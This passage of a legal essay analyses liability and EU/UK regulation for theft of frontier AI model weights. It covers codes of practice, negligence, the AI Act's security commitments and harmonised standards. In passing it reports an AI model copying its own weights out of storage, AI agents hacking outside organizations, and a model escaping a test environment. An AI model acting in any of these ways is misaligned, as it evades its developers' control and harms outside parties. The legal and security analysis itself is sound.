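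If an approved code calls for a particular guard on a machine, for example, an employer may use a different guard but must be ready to show that it met the same legal requirement. Section 17 has no matching rule that following the code proves compliance. But the Health and Safety Commission's *Management of health and safety at work* stated that employers who followed its advice would be "doing enough to comply with the law" on the specific matters it covered. This assurance helps an employer facing an inspector, but it does not settle a negligence claim, especially one about a matter the code left out.

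The UK government's *The Highway Code* uses "MUST" for rules that restate legal duties, and breaking one of those rules is an offense. Breaking an advisory rule is not in itself an offense, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the breach as evidence for or against liability. For example, an injured pedestrian can cite the code against a driver who followed too closely, and the driver can cite it against a pedestrian who stepped out without looking.

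If Parliament gave an AI security code the same status as an approved safety code, the code would help prosecutors more than developers. In a prosecution, a departure from the code would shift the burden of proof to the developer. A civil court could still consider what the developer knew, even if the developer had complied with the code.

### The UK code on AI cyber security

The British government has so far chosen something weaker, the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025). The code contains thirteen principles and uses "shall" to mark its requirements, which are not legal duties. The government meant it as the basis for a global standard of baseline security requirements. No statute specifies how a court should treat compliance with the code or departure from it, so a court would apply the ordinary law of negligence.

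The AI code can still be useful to a developer despite its lack of legal status, since the 1972 code had none either and protected most employers for almost two decades. Lord Dyson applied his reasoning to practice that is "officially required or recommended". The AI code's lack of detail is a more serious problem. The 1972 code gave employers a number, but the AI code's only instruction on model weights is that, where they could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place".

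To decide what protection is proportionate, a court must ask how the weights could be misused and who might try to steal them. The code requires developers to analyze threats and manage risks, so the court can often find the answers in the developer's own analysis. If the developer concluded that organized criminals were likely to try to steal the weights, protection that would stop only casual intruders is hardly proportionate. In that case, the developer's superior knowledge may not only limit its reliance on the code but also show that it never complied.

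The code also requires security testing before release and warns that AI systems will carry higher risk even after developers apply controls. Lord Kerr would probably treat this warning, like the one about noise, as a reason to find out more. On the majority's approach, the warning would matter less if the code set an acceptable level of risk, but it largely leaves that judgment to each organization.

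### When a developer's own documents defeat reliance

A claimant could use several kinds of document that frontier developers produce. Developers publish assessments of who might attack them, along with security targets based on the attackers they intend to stop. Some of those targets are stricter than a general code. Developers also keep internal reports of simulated attacks by their own staff or outside testers.

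The most damaging evidence against a developer is a test report that describes the route the thief later used. Suppose a developer complies with a code, but in January its testers copy the weights from a poorly protected backup server. They tell the head of security, who could close the route in two weeks but does not, and a thief uses it in June. The report gives the developer fresh knowledge even by Lord Mance's strict test, and the code's failure to mention backup servers would be a poor excuse. Similarly, under some American data security statutes, a company that ignores notice of a threat can lose its statutory defense.

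The developer would have a better defense if the theft had happened a week after the report, or if the repair required rebuilding a data center. Judge Inglis allowed the knitting companies two years to survey their factories, train staff and provide protection. Two years would be far too long to fix many software weaknesses, but a court should still ask how long the repair would reasonably take and what the developer could do in the meantime, such as moving the backup or giving fewer people access to it.

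Published targets are weaker evidence. A developer that announces it intends to withstand well-funded criminal groups can hardly deny that it foresaw them. But the target may reflect only a stricter opinion about acceptable risk, and Lord Mance and Lord Dyson disagreed on that question. Many American courts let juries consider a company's internal rules without treating them as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise write undemanding ones. That seems the right way to treat a security target. A missed target may show that the developer thought a precaution necessary and affordable, particularly if it had said the precaution was already in place, but a target for 2028 does not show that the developer was careless in 2026.

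A developer's admission that some attackers would succeed is not enough on its own to prove negligence. If a developer writes that it could not stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and one then steals the weights, the claimant must still identify a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. In *Doherty v Rugby Joinery* (2004), Lady Justice Hale distinguished awareness of a risk from a duty to take particular steps against it.

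Who in the company knew also matters. In 1983 an insurer surveyed one of the factories for which Quantum was responsible and recommended ear protection above 87 decibels. But the group had no central safety department, and Judge Inglis found that its management knew no more than most employers did. A developer with a large security team that reports to its executives could not easily claim that its management knew so little. Its submissions to government may also count. If it opposes a security rule only because of the cost, it resembles Courtaulds. If its lobbying weakened the code, it also loses some of the protection that Lord Dyson would otherwise allow.

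### Does this punish candor?

Judge Inglis admitted that it was "not attractive" for companies with safety departments to be worse off than "those who wallow in relative ignorance". Nobody at Guy Warwick appears to have known that the 1972 code existed, yet its potential liability began five years later than Courtaulds's. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to run fewer tests, write less down and publish vaguer targets. This would be bad for AI security, because much of the useful information comes from developers' attempts to break into their own systems.

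One reply is that the *Stokes* test covers what a defendant ought to know, as well as what it knows, so a developer that avoids testing may be careless for that reason alone. *Baker* limits this reply, because ignorance did not make Guy Warwick liable while most of its industry was equally incurious. The reply is stronger for frontier developers because the UK code requires threat analysis and security testing, and a developer that avoids them cannot claim to have followed the code. Some disclosure is also mandatory, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe publicly how they secure unreleased weights.

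Another reply is that the law penalizes a company for failing to act on what it knows, not for knowing it. Courtaulds could have avoided the liability that began in 1985 by providing ear protectors, with proper instruction, by that year.

Records can also help the company that keeps them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough risk-management records can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. It also describes a study of Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. The first finding rests on professional opinion rather than lawsuit results, and it probably holds only for companies that act on what they record. A file is strong evidence of care if it shows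 that a developer found a weakness, compared the possible repairs and chose one for good reasons, but strong evidence against it if it shows that warnings went unanswered.

These replies work well for test results, because a developer that learns of a way to steal its weights should act on it, but they work less well for voluntary targets. A developer that promises more than its competitors and falls slightly short may still be better protected than they are, and a court that treated the promise as the legal standard would encourage other developers to promise less. Lord Mance's distinction would avoid most of this harm, but a developer in England can't rely on it because it did not win a majority.

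## What following the EU Code of Practice shows the regulator

The British AI code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes security a legal duty for the most capable models. Article 55(1)(d) requires their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market, to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those at or near the frontier whose misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

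The Act doesn't define "adequate". One of the explanatory recitals before its articles mentions model theft and recommends securing weights, servers and data sets, but it ties the amount of protection to the circumstances and the risks. The Code of Practice gives developers more specific guidance. Its longest chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments on managing systemic risk, including Commitment 6 on security.

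### A goal that the developer writes itself

Under Commitment 6, a Signatory must protect its model well enough that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release are "acceptable". The Signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, but must write them down, leave a safety margin and justify the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The commitment lasts until the Signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

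Measure 6.1 requires the Signatory to define a Security Goal specifying which attackers its security should stop. Every goal must include outside groups without state backing that are comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. These groups have major hacking infrastructure of their own but start with no access to the developer. The definition closely follows RAND's 2024 description of cybercrime syndicates.

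Every goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, and people who leak information by accident. An AI model can be an insider too, because the Code treats a model copying its own weights out of secure storage as a threat.

This minimum rises as AI tools improve, because the same ten professionals with €1 million can do more. Defenses that would have stopped them in 2025 may not stop them two years later, so a developer that never updates its defenses could fall below the minimum.

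The goal must also include "other expected threat actors", given what the model can do now and what the developer expects it to do later. The Code does not settle whether these include foreign intelligence services. A developer could plausibly leave them out for a model that is only slightly better than what anyone can download, but this would be much harder to defend for a model that finds unknown software flaws or gives real help with biological weapons.

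### Objectives and default measures

Measure 6.2 requires security measures appropriate to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the chapter. Each of the appendix's five parts pairs several objectives with default measures. The table gives one pair from each part.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objective | Default measure |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders off the company's network | Strong access controls, including multi-factor authentication |
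| Unreleased weights | Account for every stored copy | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Interfaces to the weights | Make it harder to extract the weights | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Stop would-be thieves from getting jobs with access | Background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights |
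| Assurance | Find gaps in network and physical access | Frequent simulated attacks |

The part on unreleased weights is the most demanding. Besides the register, it calls for at least 256-bit encryption and for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the developer does not manage. The developer should decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, it should also use confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while a processor is working on them.

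Limits on output are useful because weights are large. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in less than two minutes at ten gigabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which would give the security team time to notice.

A Signatory may replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective, for instance because its infrastructure is unusual. A developer that keeps its weights in a single sealed cluster of machines whose hardware cannot export them might argue that it can account for every copy without a conventional register. A British employer that departs from an approved safety code usually has to defend its choice only if it is prosecuted, but a Signatory must justify the substitute to the AI Office in a report due when it puts the model on the market.

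Adopting all the default measures may still not be enough. Measure 6.2 requires whatever is appropriate to meet the developer's security goal, including the measures in Appendix 4, and the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. The Appendix 4 list is the same for every goal. A developer that intends to stop only criminals and insiders may need little beyond it, but one that intends to stop an intelligence service will have to work out most of the extra measures for itself.

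Many of the default measures leave room for judgment. The developer must recheck who and what has access to the weights at least every six months, which an auditor can easily confirm. But the Code calls for confidential computing, simulated attacks, outside security reviews and rewards for people who report flaws only "as appropriate". It calls for outside reviews only if the developer's internal expertise is inadequate, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

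### Staged protection and exempt models

A Signatory may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. This makes sense early in training, when a model may barely produce coherent sentences and is hardly worth stealing. Delaying measures is riskier near the end of training, because a thief with enough computing power could finish training the model. If a partly trained model is stolen, the developer will need to show that its protection suited the model's abilities at the time of the theft. Its case will be weak if it had not tested the model for months and was relying on an old estimate of those abilities.

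The Code also exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that is already free. Commitment 6 can therefore stop applying to a model as soon as another company publishes the weights of a better one.

The exemption is hard to apply because the Code does not specify how to compare two models with different strengths. A model trained for virology might be worse than a free competitor at writing, programming and mathematics but better at designing pathogens. A developer that called this model inferior based on an average score would be ignoring the capability that makes its theft dangerous. Under the Code, commitments must be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office would have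 good grounds to reject that comparison.

Article 55(1)(d) does not contain the exemption found in Commitment 6. If the AI Act still classes the model as one with systemic risk, the developer still has a legal duty to protect it adequately, even though Commitment 6 no longer applies. In practice, the AI Office could hardly fine a developer for relying on the exemption in good faith, since the Commission assessed the Code as adequate with the exemption in it. But nothing in the Act would allow a developer to remove all protection from such a model.

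### Judging compliance after a theft

If a Signatory's goal covers criminal groups and insiders, and criminals steal its weights from a backup server missing from the register, the Signatory has failed to carry out a default measure. Unless it had an equivalent measure in place, it has departed from the Code.

The case is less clear if the developer had every listed measure in place and the criminals used a previously unknown flaw in common software. The developer had undertaken to stop attackers of this type, but the theft alone does not show that its measures fell short of that goal. The AI Office would need to look at how the theft unfolded. The developer was probably not doing what it had promised if the thieves spent eleven days copying the weights while alerts went unread, but its measures may still have been appropriate if they used the unknown flaw and were gone within minutes.

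Suppose a foreign intelligence service, which the Security Goal does not cover, stole the weights. The theft would not necessarily show that the developer neglected any listed measure, but the AI Office could ask whether the goal was too modest. If the model had obvious military uses, or if the developer's own threat assessment named that service as a likely attacker, the service was an "expected" threat actor and the goal should have covered it. The plan would then have fallen short of Measure 6.1, even though the developer carried it out faithfully.

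A developer that claims to have followed the Code is asserting both facts, such as the existence of a register, and its own judgments, such as whether a substitute measure was equivalent and whether the security goal suited the model. The AI Office may reject those judgments. In *Baker*, the English noise case, the 90-decibel limit protected most employers because officials had decided how much risk was acceptable. The EU Code leaves much of that decision to the developer, so the developer has less to rely on when someone challenges it.

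Like other voluntary targets, Security Goals can make a developer that narrowly misses a high goal look worse on paper than a competitor that meets a low one. The AI Office can reduce this problem by examining whether each goal suits the model. It receives reports from all the Signatories, so it can see when one has set a much lower goal than its competitors.

In its Safety and Security Model Report, a developer must describe its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal. It must also explain how far the measures match outside guidance such as RAND's, and include any available reports of independent security reviews. The developer must specifically justify each substitute measure but only has to describe the goal. It must, however, justify its overall conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, and a weak goal should make that harder. The report is due by the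 time the model goes on the market, so a theft during training may happen before the AI Office has seen any explanation of how the developer protected that model.

The Signatory should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a theft. The final report must identify the root cause, including any safeguard that failed or that the thieves bypassed. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office will often use the facts in the root cause analysis to decide whether the Signatory followed the Code.

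### Evidence without a presumption

Article 55(2) of the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can therefore accept that a developer followed the Code and still find its security inadequate. Departing from the Code is also not itself an infringement, so a Signatory that breaks a commitment may still satisfy Article 55(1)(d) if its security was adequate.

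Article 55(2) attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, not to the Code, and no harmonised standard yet covers the duty to protect models. Some accounts overstate the Code's legal force. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, wrote shortly after the Code's publication that it offers a "presumption of conformity".

According to recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This answers CSET better than the warning about conclusive evidence, which does not by itself refute CSET because a rebuttable presumption is not conclusive either. A recital does not create legal rules, but this one confirms the natural reading of Article 55(2).

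The mistake matters because a presumption of compliance would require the AI Office to treat a Signatory as compliant until it had evidence to the contrary. Without that presumption, the AI Office weighs adherence to the Code along with everything else, much as a court weighs evidence of care. CSET was right that signing brings practical advantages. The Commission has said it will generally trust Signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments, while other developers can expect more requests for information. But this is an enforcement policy, and the Commission can change it.

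### What "approved" means

The Code's legal basis was open to doubt during its first year. Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code, but Article 56(6) originally set out two procedures. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether a code adequately covered the duties in the Act. Separately, the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union through an implementing act, a formal measure that requires a vote by a committee of member states.

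Only the provision on implementing acts used the word "approve", and in its published answers to questions about the Code, the Commission seemed to treat such an act as necessary. On that view, the Code had no legal effect when the first 26 companies signed it, because the Commission had not adopted an implementing act. In its July 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission said a favorable assessment was enough. The Commission and the Board published favorable assessments on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. The guidelines' reading also fits EU data protection law, under which an authority can approve a code of conduct without giving it general validity.

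The effect of general validity was unclear. It might have made the Code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it, such as Meta, or it might have added little to a favorable assessment.

The Digital Omnibus removed most of this uncertainty. It took effect in late July 2026, three days after its publication, according to Cuatrecasas' law firm summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new Article 56(6) drops both the implementing act and general validity. The Commission now assesses a code's adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still uses the word "approved", which almost certainly refers to this assessment now that the implementing act is gone. Recital 41 supports that reading, since it provides that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed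 as adequate".

In August 2025 the Commission and the Board assessed the Code and concluded that its commitments, if followed, cover the duties in the Act. They did not examine whether any company had chosen a suitable Security Goal or carried out its measures.

### How compliance affects a fine

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, the limit would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

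Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine. The Commission has indicated that it may treat fulfilled commitments as a mitigating factor. No rule fixes the size of the reduction, and a company that signed the Code and then ignored it could hardly expect one. Because the reduction applies only when a developer has already infringed the Act, it can make the fine smaller but does not protect the developer from liability.

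Compliance may help more at an earlier stage, because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. A developer whose protection proved inadequate could argue that it had reasonably relied on a code the Commission had assessed as adequate. This argument is good if a default measure from Appendix 4 was too weak, but poor if the weakness was in the Security Goal, because the developer wrote that goal itself.

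### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If discussions are not enough, the AI Office can demand information, seek access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, or impose a fine. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. After a theft, a recall cannot reach the thief's copy, so an order to improve the security of the developer's remaining models would be more useful.

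The AI Office may also hear about weak security before a theft. It has opened a secure channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For example, an engineer could report that the register of weights was badly out of date.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Some questions concerned theft. According to Euractiv's French-language report *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how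 developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. More than thirty companies had to answer questions about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models received the security questions.

One of the more practical benefits of following the Code is that a Signatory should be able to answer such questions largely from its Model Report. But signing does not prevent the AI Office from investigating. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating them over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

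The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and lawyers disagree about the answer. A similar dispute could arise if thieves stole the weights of a model that its developer had never released. The Code covers the whole life of a model, including development before it reaches the market. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a developer that followed the Code for an unreleased model might still argue, after a theft, that the AI Office has no power to fine it.

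The first decisions may help to answer that question. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. But those cases concern the escaped agents, and the AI Office has not yet ruled publicly on whether any developer's Security Goal was ambitious enough.

The AI Office may not have the staff to examine many developers' security goals closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain study that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If officials accept most goals without much scrutiny, they may first examine a developer's goal seriously only after a theft, when they already know which attacker it left out.

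## Presumption of conformity and its force in European civil courts

Harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity that the Code of Practice lacks, but none yet covers the security of frontier models. Even if one did, a judge hearing a victim's claim for damages would probably not have to apply the presumption.

### How a standard acquires legal force

Article 40 of the AI Act sets out the general presumption of conformity, and the second sentence of Article 55(2) applies it to models with systemic risk. The technique is much older than the Act. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a note on a leading case, explains that since 1985 EU legislation on many products has contained only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to private standards bodies made up of experts and business representatives.

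The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how a standard comes to create a presumption of conformity. The Commission sends a request that identifies the legal requirements the standard should cover. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, draft AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the text. After the organizations publish a standard, the Commission compares it with the AI Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements. A standard that the Commission has not listed creates no presumption, whatever its quality.

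Under Article 40, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duty in question. A future standard might cover encryption, network access and the physical security of data centers, but not staff. A developer that met every clause would have the presumption on those subjects. If an employee then stole the weights, the AI Office could find the developer's protection against insiders inadequate without having to rebut a presumption. A developer can also comply with only part of a standard, in which case the presumption covers only the duties that part addresses.

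The Commission's FAQ describes the presumption as shifting the burden to public authorities "to disprove conformity". After a theft, the AI Office could do that most easily by showing that the developer had not followed the standard, for instance because it had left a backup server unencrypted. It would be harder to show that the standard itself demanded too little. Under the EU's general regulation on standards, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a listed standard, and the Commission can then restrict the listing or withdraw it. If thieves stole weights from several compliant developers in the same way, that would be a good reason to object.

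### No standard for frontier models

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for AI providers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. JTC 21 had been working since June 2021. The standard applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. Even this standard has little legal effect for now, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus.

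The Commission has also requested a cybersecurity standard, but that request, too, concerns high-risk systems, and the corresponding article of the Act deals largely with attacks such as tampering with training data or feeding a system deceptive inputs. A developer that met the standard would gain no presumption of conformity with Article 55(1)(d), the duty to protect a frontier model. It could still offer its compliance as ordinary evidence, to the extent that the same controls protected the weights.

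The Commission does not appear to have requested any standard for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a standard listed today would create a presumption of conformity for defenses against attackers whose tools are improving quickly, and the slow listing procedure would make it hard to keep the standard up to date.

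The drafting process is also under criticism. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to another Ombudsman document, a complainant had questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21. Neither issue would cancel a presumption before the AI Office, but both could matter to a judge who is free to decide how much weight to give a standard, much as the ladder makers' role in writing their own standard mattered to Justice Donohue in Pennsylvania.

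### Crushed stone in Ballymun

The Court of Justice of the European Union's decision in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) is the main authority on whether a presumption of conformity binds a judge in a private dispute. James Elliott built a youth center in Ballymun, Dublin, and laid its floors on compacted stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. After the work was complete, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. James Elliott spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt.

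The Irish High Court found that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. Tests on stone dug out of the building showed that the stone's sulphur content did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard. The court held that Irish Asphalt had broken two terms that Irish law adds to sales contracts, one requiring goods to be of merchantable quality and the other requiring them to be fit for their purpose.

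On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a judge had to presume that stone produced in accordance with the standard was merchantable and fit for its purpose. If so, it asked whether a buyer could rebut the presumption only with the standard's own tests, performed on delivery. A yes to the second question would have weakened the builder's case, because its evidence came from stone already laid under the floor.

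The Court first held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it, because the Commission initiates and supervises the work and compliance has legal effects. But it also held that the Irish judge did not have to apply the presumption. The directive on construction products aimed only to remove obstacles to trade, and the presumption existed to let compliant products circulate freely. National law determined whether a supplier had kept its contract. The standard's testing rules did not bind the judge either, so the judge could accept later tests.

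The Court thus separated permission to sell from liability to the buyer. A member state may not demand more than the standard as a condition of sale, and the Court had ruled against Germany in 2014 for doing so with construction products. A supplier could object that this distinction makes little practical difference, because if judges can award damages over a compliant product, sellers will treat the judges' view as one more requirement. The Court answered a similar argument when it considered whether Ireland should have notified the Commission of its sales law as a "technical regulation". It held that Ireland did not have to, because the implied terms applied to sales of all products and did not prescribe the characteristics of any particular one.

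Since the stone had failed the standard, the builder might well have won even if the presumption had applied. However, the Court's reasoning does not depend on that failure and would also apply to a product that passed every test.

### From contract to negligence

The same reasoning fits negligence fairly well. The duty to take reasonable care is at least as general as the law of sales, and it was not enacted to regulate access to the market for AI models. If a harmonised standard on weight security existed, a judge could therefore still ask whether a careful developer would have done more than it required. The judge could also consider evidence from a forensic examination made after the theft, even if the standard prescribed a yearly audit.

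Article 40 of the AI Act creates a presumption of conformity with the Act's own obligations, and a duty of care toward the victim is not one of them. A developer might answer that the Act has wider aims than the old construction directive, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights as well as trade, so its standards may settle how much safety is enough. This argument has some force, but the Act's recitals preserve people's existing rights to compensation under other EU law, which would be odd if compliance with the Act were meant to settle liability. *James Elliott* holds only that a judge is not obliged to apply the presumption, so a national court may still treat a standard as persuasive evidence, and many do.

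In Germany, for example, section 823(1) of the Civil Code requires a person who negligently harms someone's body, health or property to pay compensation. Someone in control of a source of danger must take the precautions that a prudent and reasonably cautious person in that line of work would consider sufficient. Judges often use technical standards to decide what those precautions are, especially the standards of DIN, the German standards institute, which also publishes European standards as German ones.

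In a 1998 dispute about sound insulation, Germany's Federal Court of Justice described DIN norms as private recommendations, not law. They may reflect the accepted rules of a trade or lag behind them, and the accepted rules are decisive. In injury cases, German judges regard norms as a particularly good guide to the safety people can expect, though not a complete one. A defendant that followed the relevant norm has a strong argument in an ordinary situation and a weaker one if it faced an unusual danger. Departing from a norm can weigh more heavily than following it, because if the harm is the kind the norm is meant to prevent, the judge may infer that the departure caused it unless the defendant shows a realistic alternative explanation.

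Germany's Federal Court of Justice expects more than customary practice from manufacturers. In a 2009 case brought by a driver whose side airbags had gone off without a collision, it measured the carmaker against the latest science and technology and pointed out that an industry's usual practice can lag behind. If judges took the same view of frontier developers, compliance with a standard several years old would be of limited use as a defense, even if the Commission still listed that standard.

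A German claimant could also try suing under section 823(2), which, like negligence per se, imposes liability for culpably breaking a statute that protects other people. If Article 55(1)(d) were such a statute, the judge would have to decide whether the developer had broken the AI Act. The presumption should then apply, because it is part of how the Act determines compliance, and the claimant would have to rebut it. *James Elliott* would not prevent this, because the claim in that case rested on Irish sales law.

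A German court is unlikely to treat Article 55 as a protective statute. A statute qualifies only if the legislature meant it to protect individuals as well as the general public, and Article 55 addresses systemic risks to the Union. No court appears to have decided the question. A claimant who lost on that point could still sue under section 823(1), where the security standard would again be only evidence of what care required.

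### The hacked tax agency

The closest EU ruling on security after a theft concerns personal data. In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data from its systems. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, identified as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals might use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

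The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) after a referral from Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, calls it the first judgment specifically about the security rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 of the GDPR requires a "controller", the organization that decides how and why to process personal data, to take security measures appropriate to the risk.

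The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, not to eliminate it. If every breach proved poor security, the controller's right to show that it had complied would be meaningless.

But the controller, not the victim, must prove that its security was appropriate. The Court based this rule on the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. It added that the right to compensation would be much less useful if people had to prove what was wrong with a computer system they had never seen. VB therefore should not have lost merely because she could not identify the agency's mistakes.

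The court must then examine the substance of the measures. It must identify the risks that the processing created, including their likelihood and severity, and decide whether the measures suited those risks, given the available technology and its cost. A controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court must consider how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had, since a policy requiring encryption, for example, would prove little if nobody had encrypted the database.

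The judge also cannot leave the decision to an expert. An expert's report may be unnecessary if, for example, an independent authority has recently reviewed the security, and it can never be automatically sufficient. The Court did not discuss how much weight a certificate of compliance deserves. But if a judge may not automatically infer adequate security from an expert's report on the system that failed, it would be strange to allow that inference from a certificate that an auditor issued months before the attack.

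The text of the GDPR supports that reading. Under Article 32(3), adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme may serve as "an element by which to demonstrate compliance", but the controller still has to prove its case on all the evidence. Another article provides that certification does not reduce a controller's responsibility. The effect is close to that of the AI Act's Code of Practice and weaker than that of a harmonised standard, although the GDPR gives victims an express right to compensation, which the AI Act does not.

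The Bulgarian agency had also argued that it could not be responsible for an attack by outsiders. The Court replied that a third party's crime does not automatically excuse a controller. The controller must pay if its own breach of the GDPR made the attack possible, but it escapes liability if it proves that its breach did not cause the damage. A developer facing a negligence claim could expect the same answer if it blamed only the thief, at least in countries where courts accept that it owed the victim a duty.

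The rule on the burden of proof is less likely to spread, because it depends on the GDPR's accountability principle. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant normally has to prove carelessness. The GDPR would also help only some victims of a weight theft. Models can memorize personal data from training, so a person whose medical details came out of a stolen model might have a claim under the GDPR. Someone injured by terrorists who used the model would have suffered a different kind of harm and would need another basis for suing.

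### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, offers an alternative that does not require proof of carelessness. It makes manufacturers liable for damage that their defective products cause. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new Directive expressly includes software, and DataGuidance (2024), a legal information service, noted that the recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers.

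Only natural persons can suffer compensable damage under the Directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. The type of loss also matters.

| Loss caused with a stolen model | Does the Directive cover this type of loss? |
|---|---|
| Hackers disable medical equipment and a patient is injured | Yes, as personal injury |
| Hackers erase a family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
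| An attack ruins a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work | Yes, because its use is not exclusively professional |
| The same attack erases client files from the laptop | No, because the owner uses those data professionally |
| A retiree sends her savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Hackers wreck a company's machinery | No, because the company is not a natural person |

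A claimant whose loss qualifies must also prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". This test suits a car that hackers can take over better than it suits weight theft, where the weakness was in the developer's storage rather than in the product that customers used. A claimant might argue that the model itself was defective because a thief could easily remove its safeguards. But that is true of practically every model whose weights can be copied, and a court may hesitate to find them all defective.

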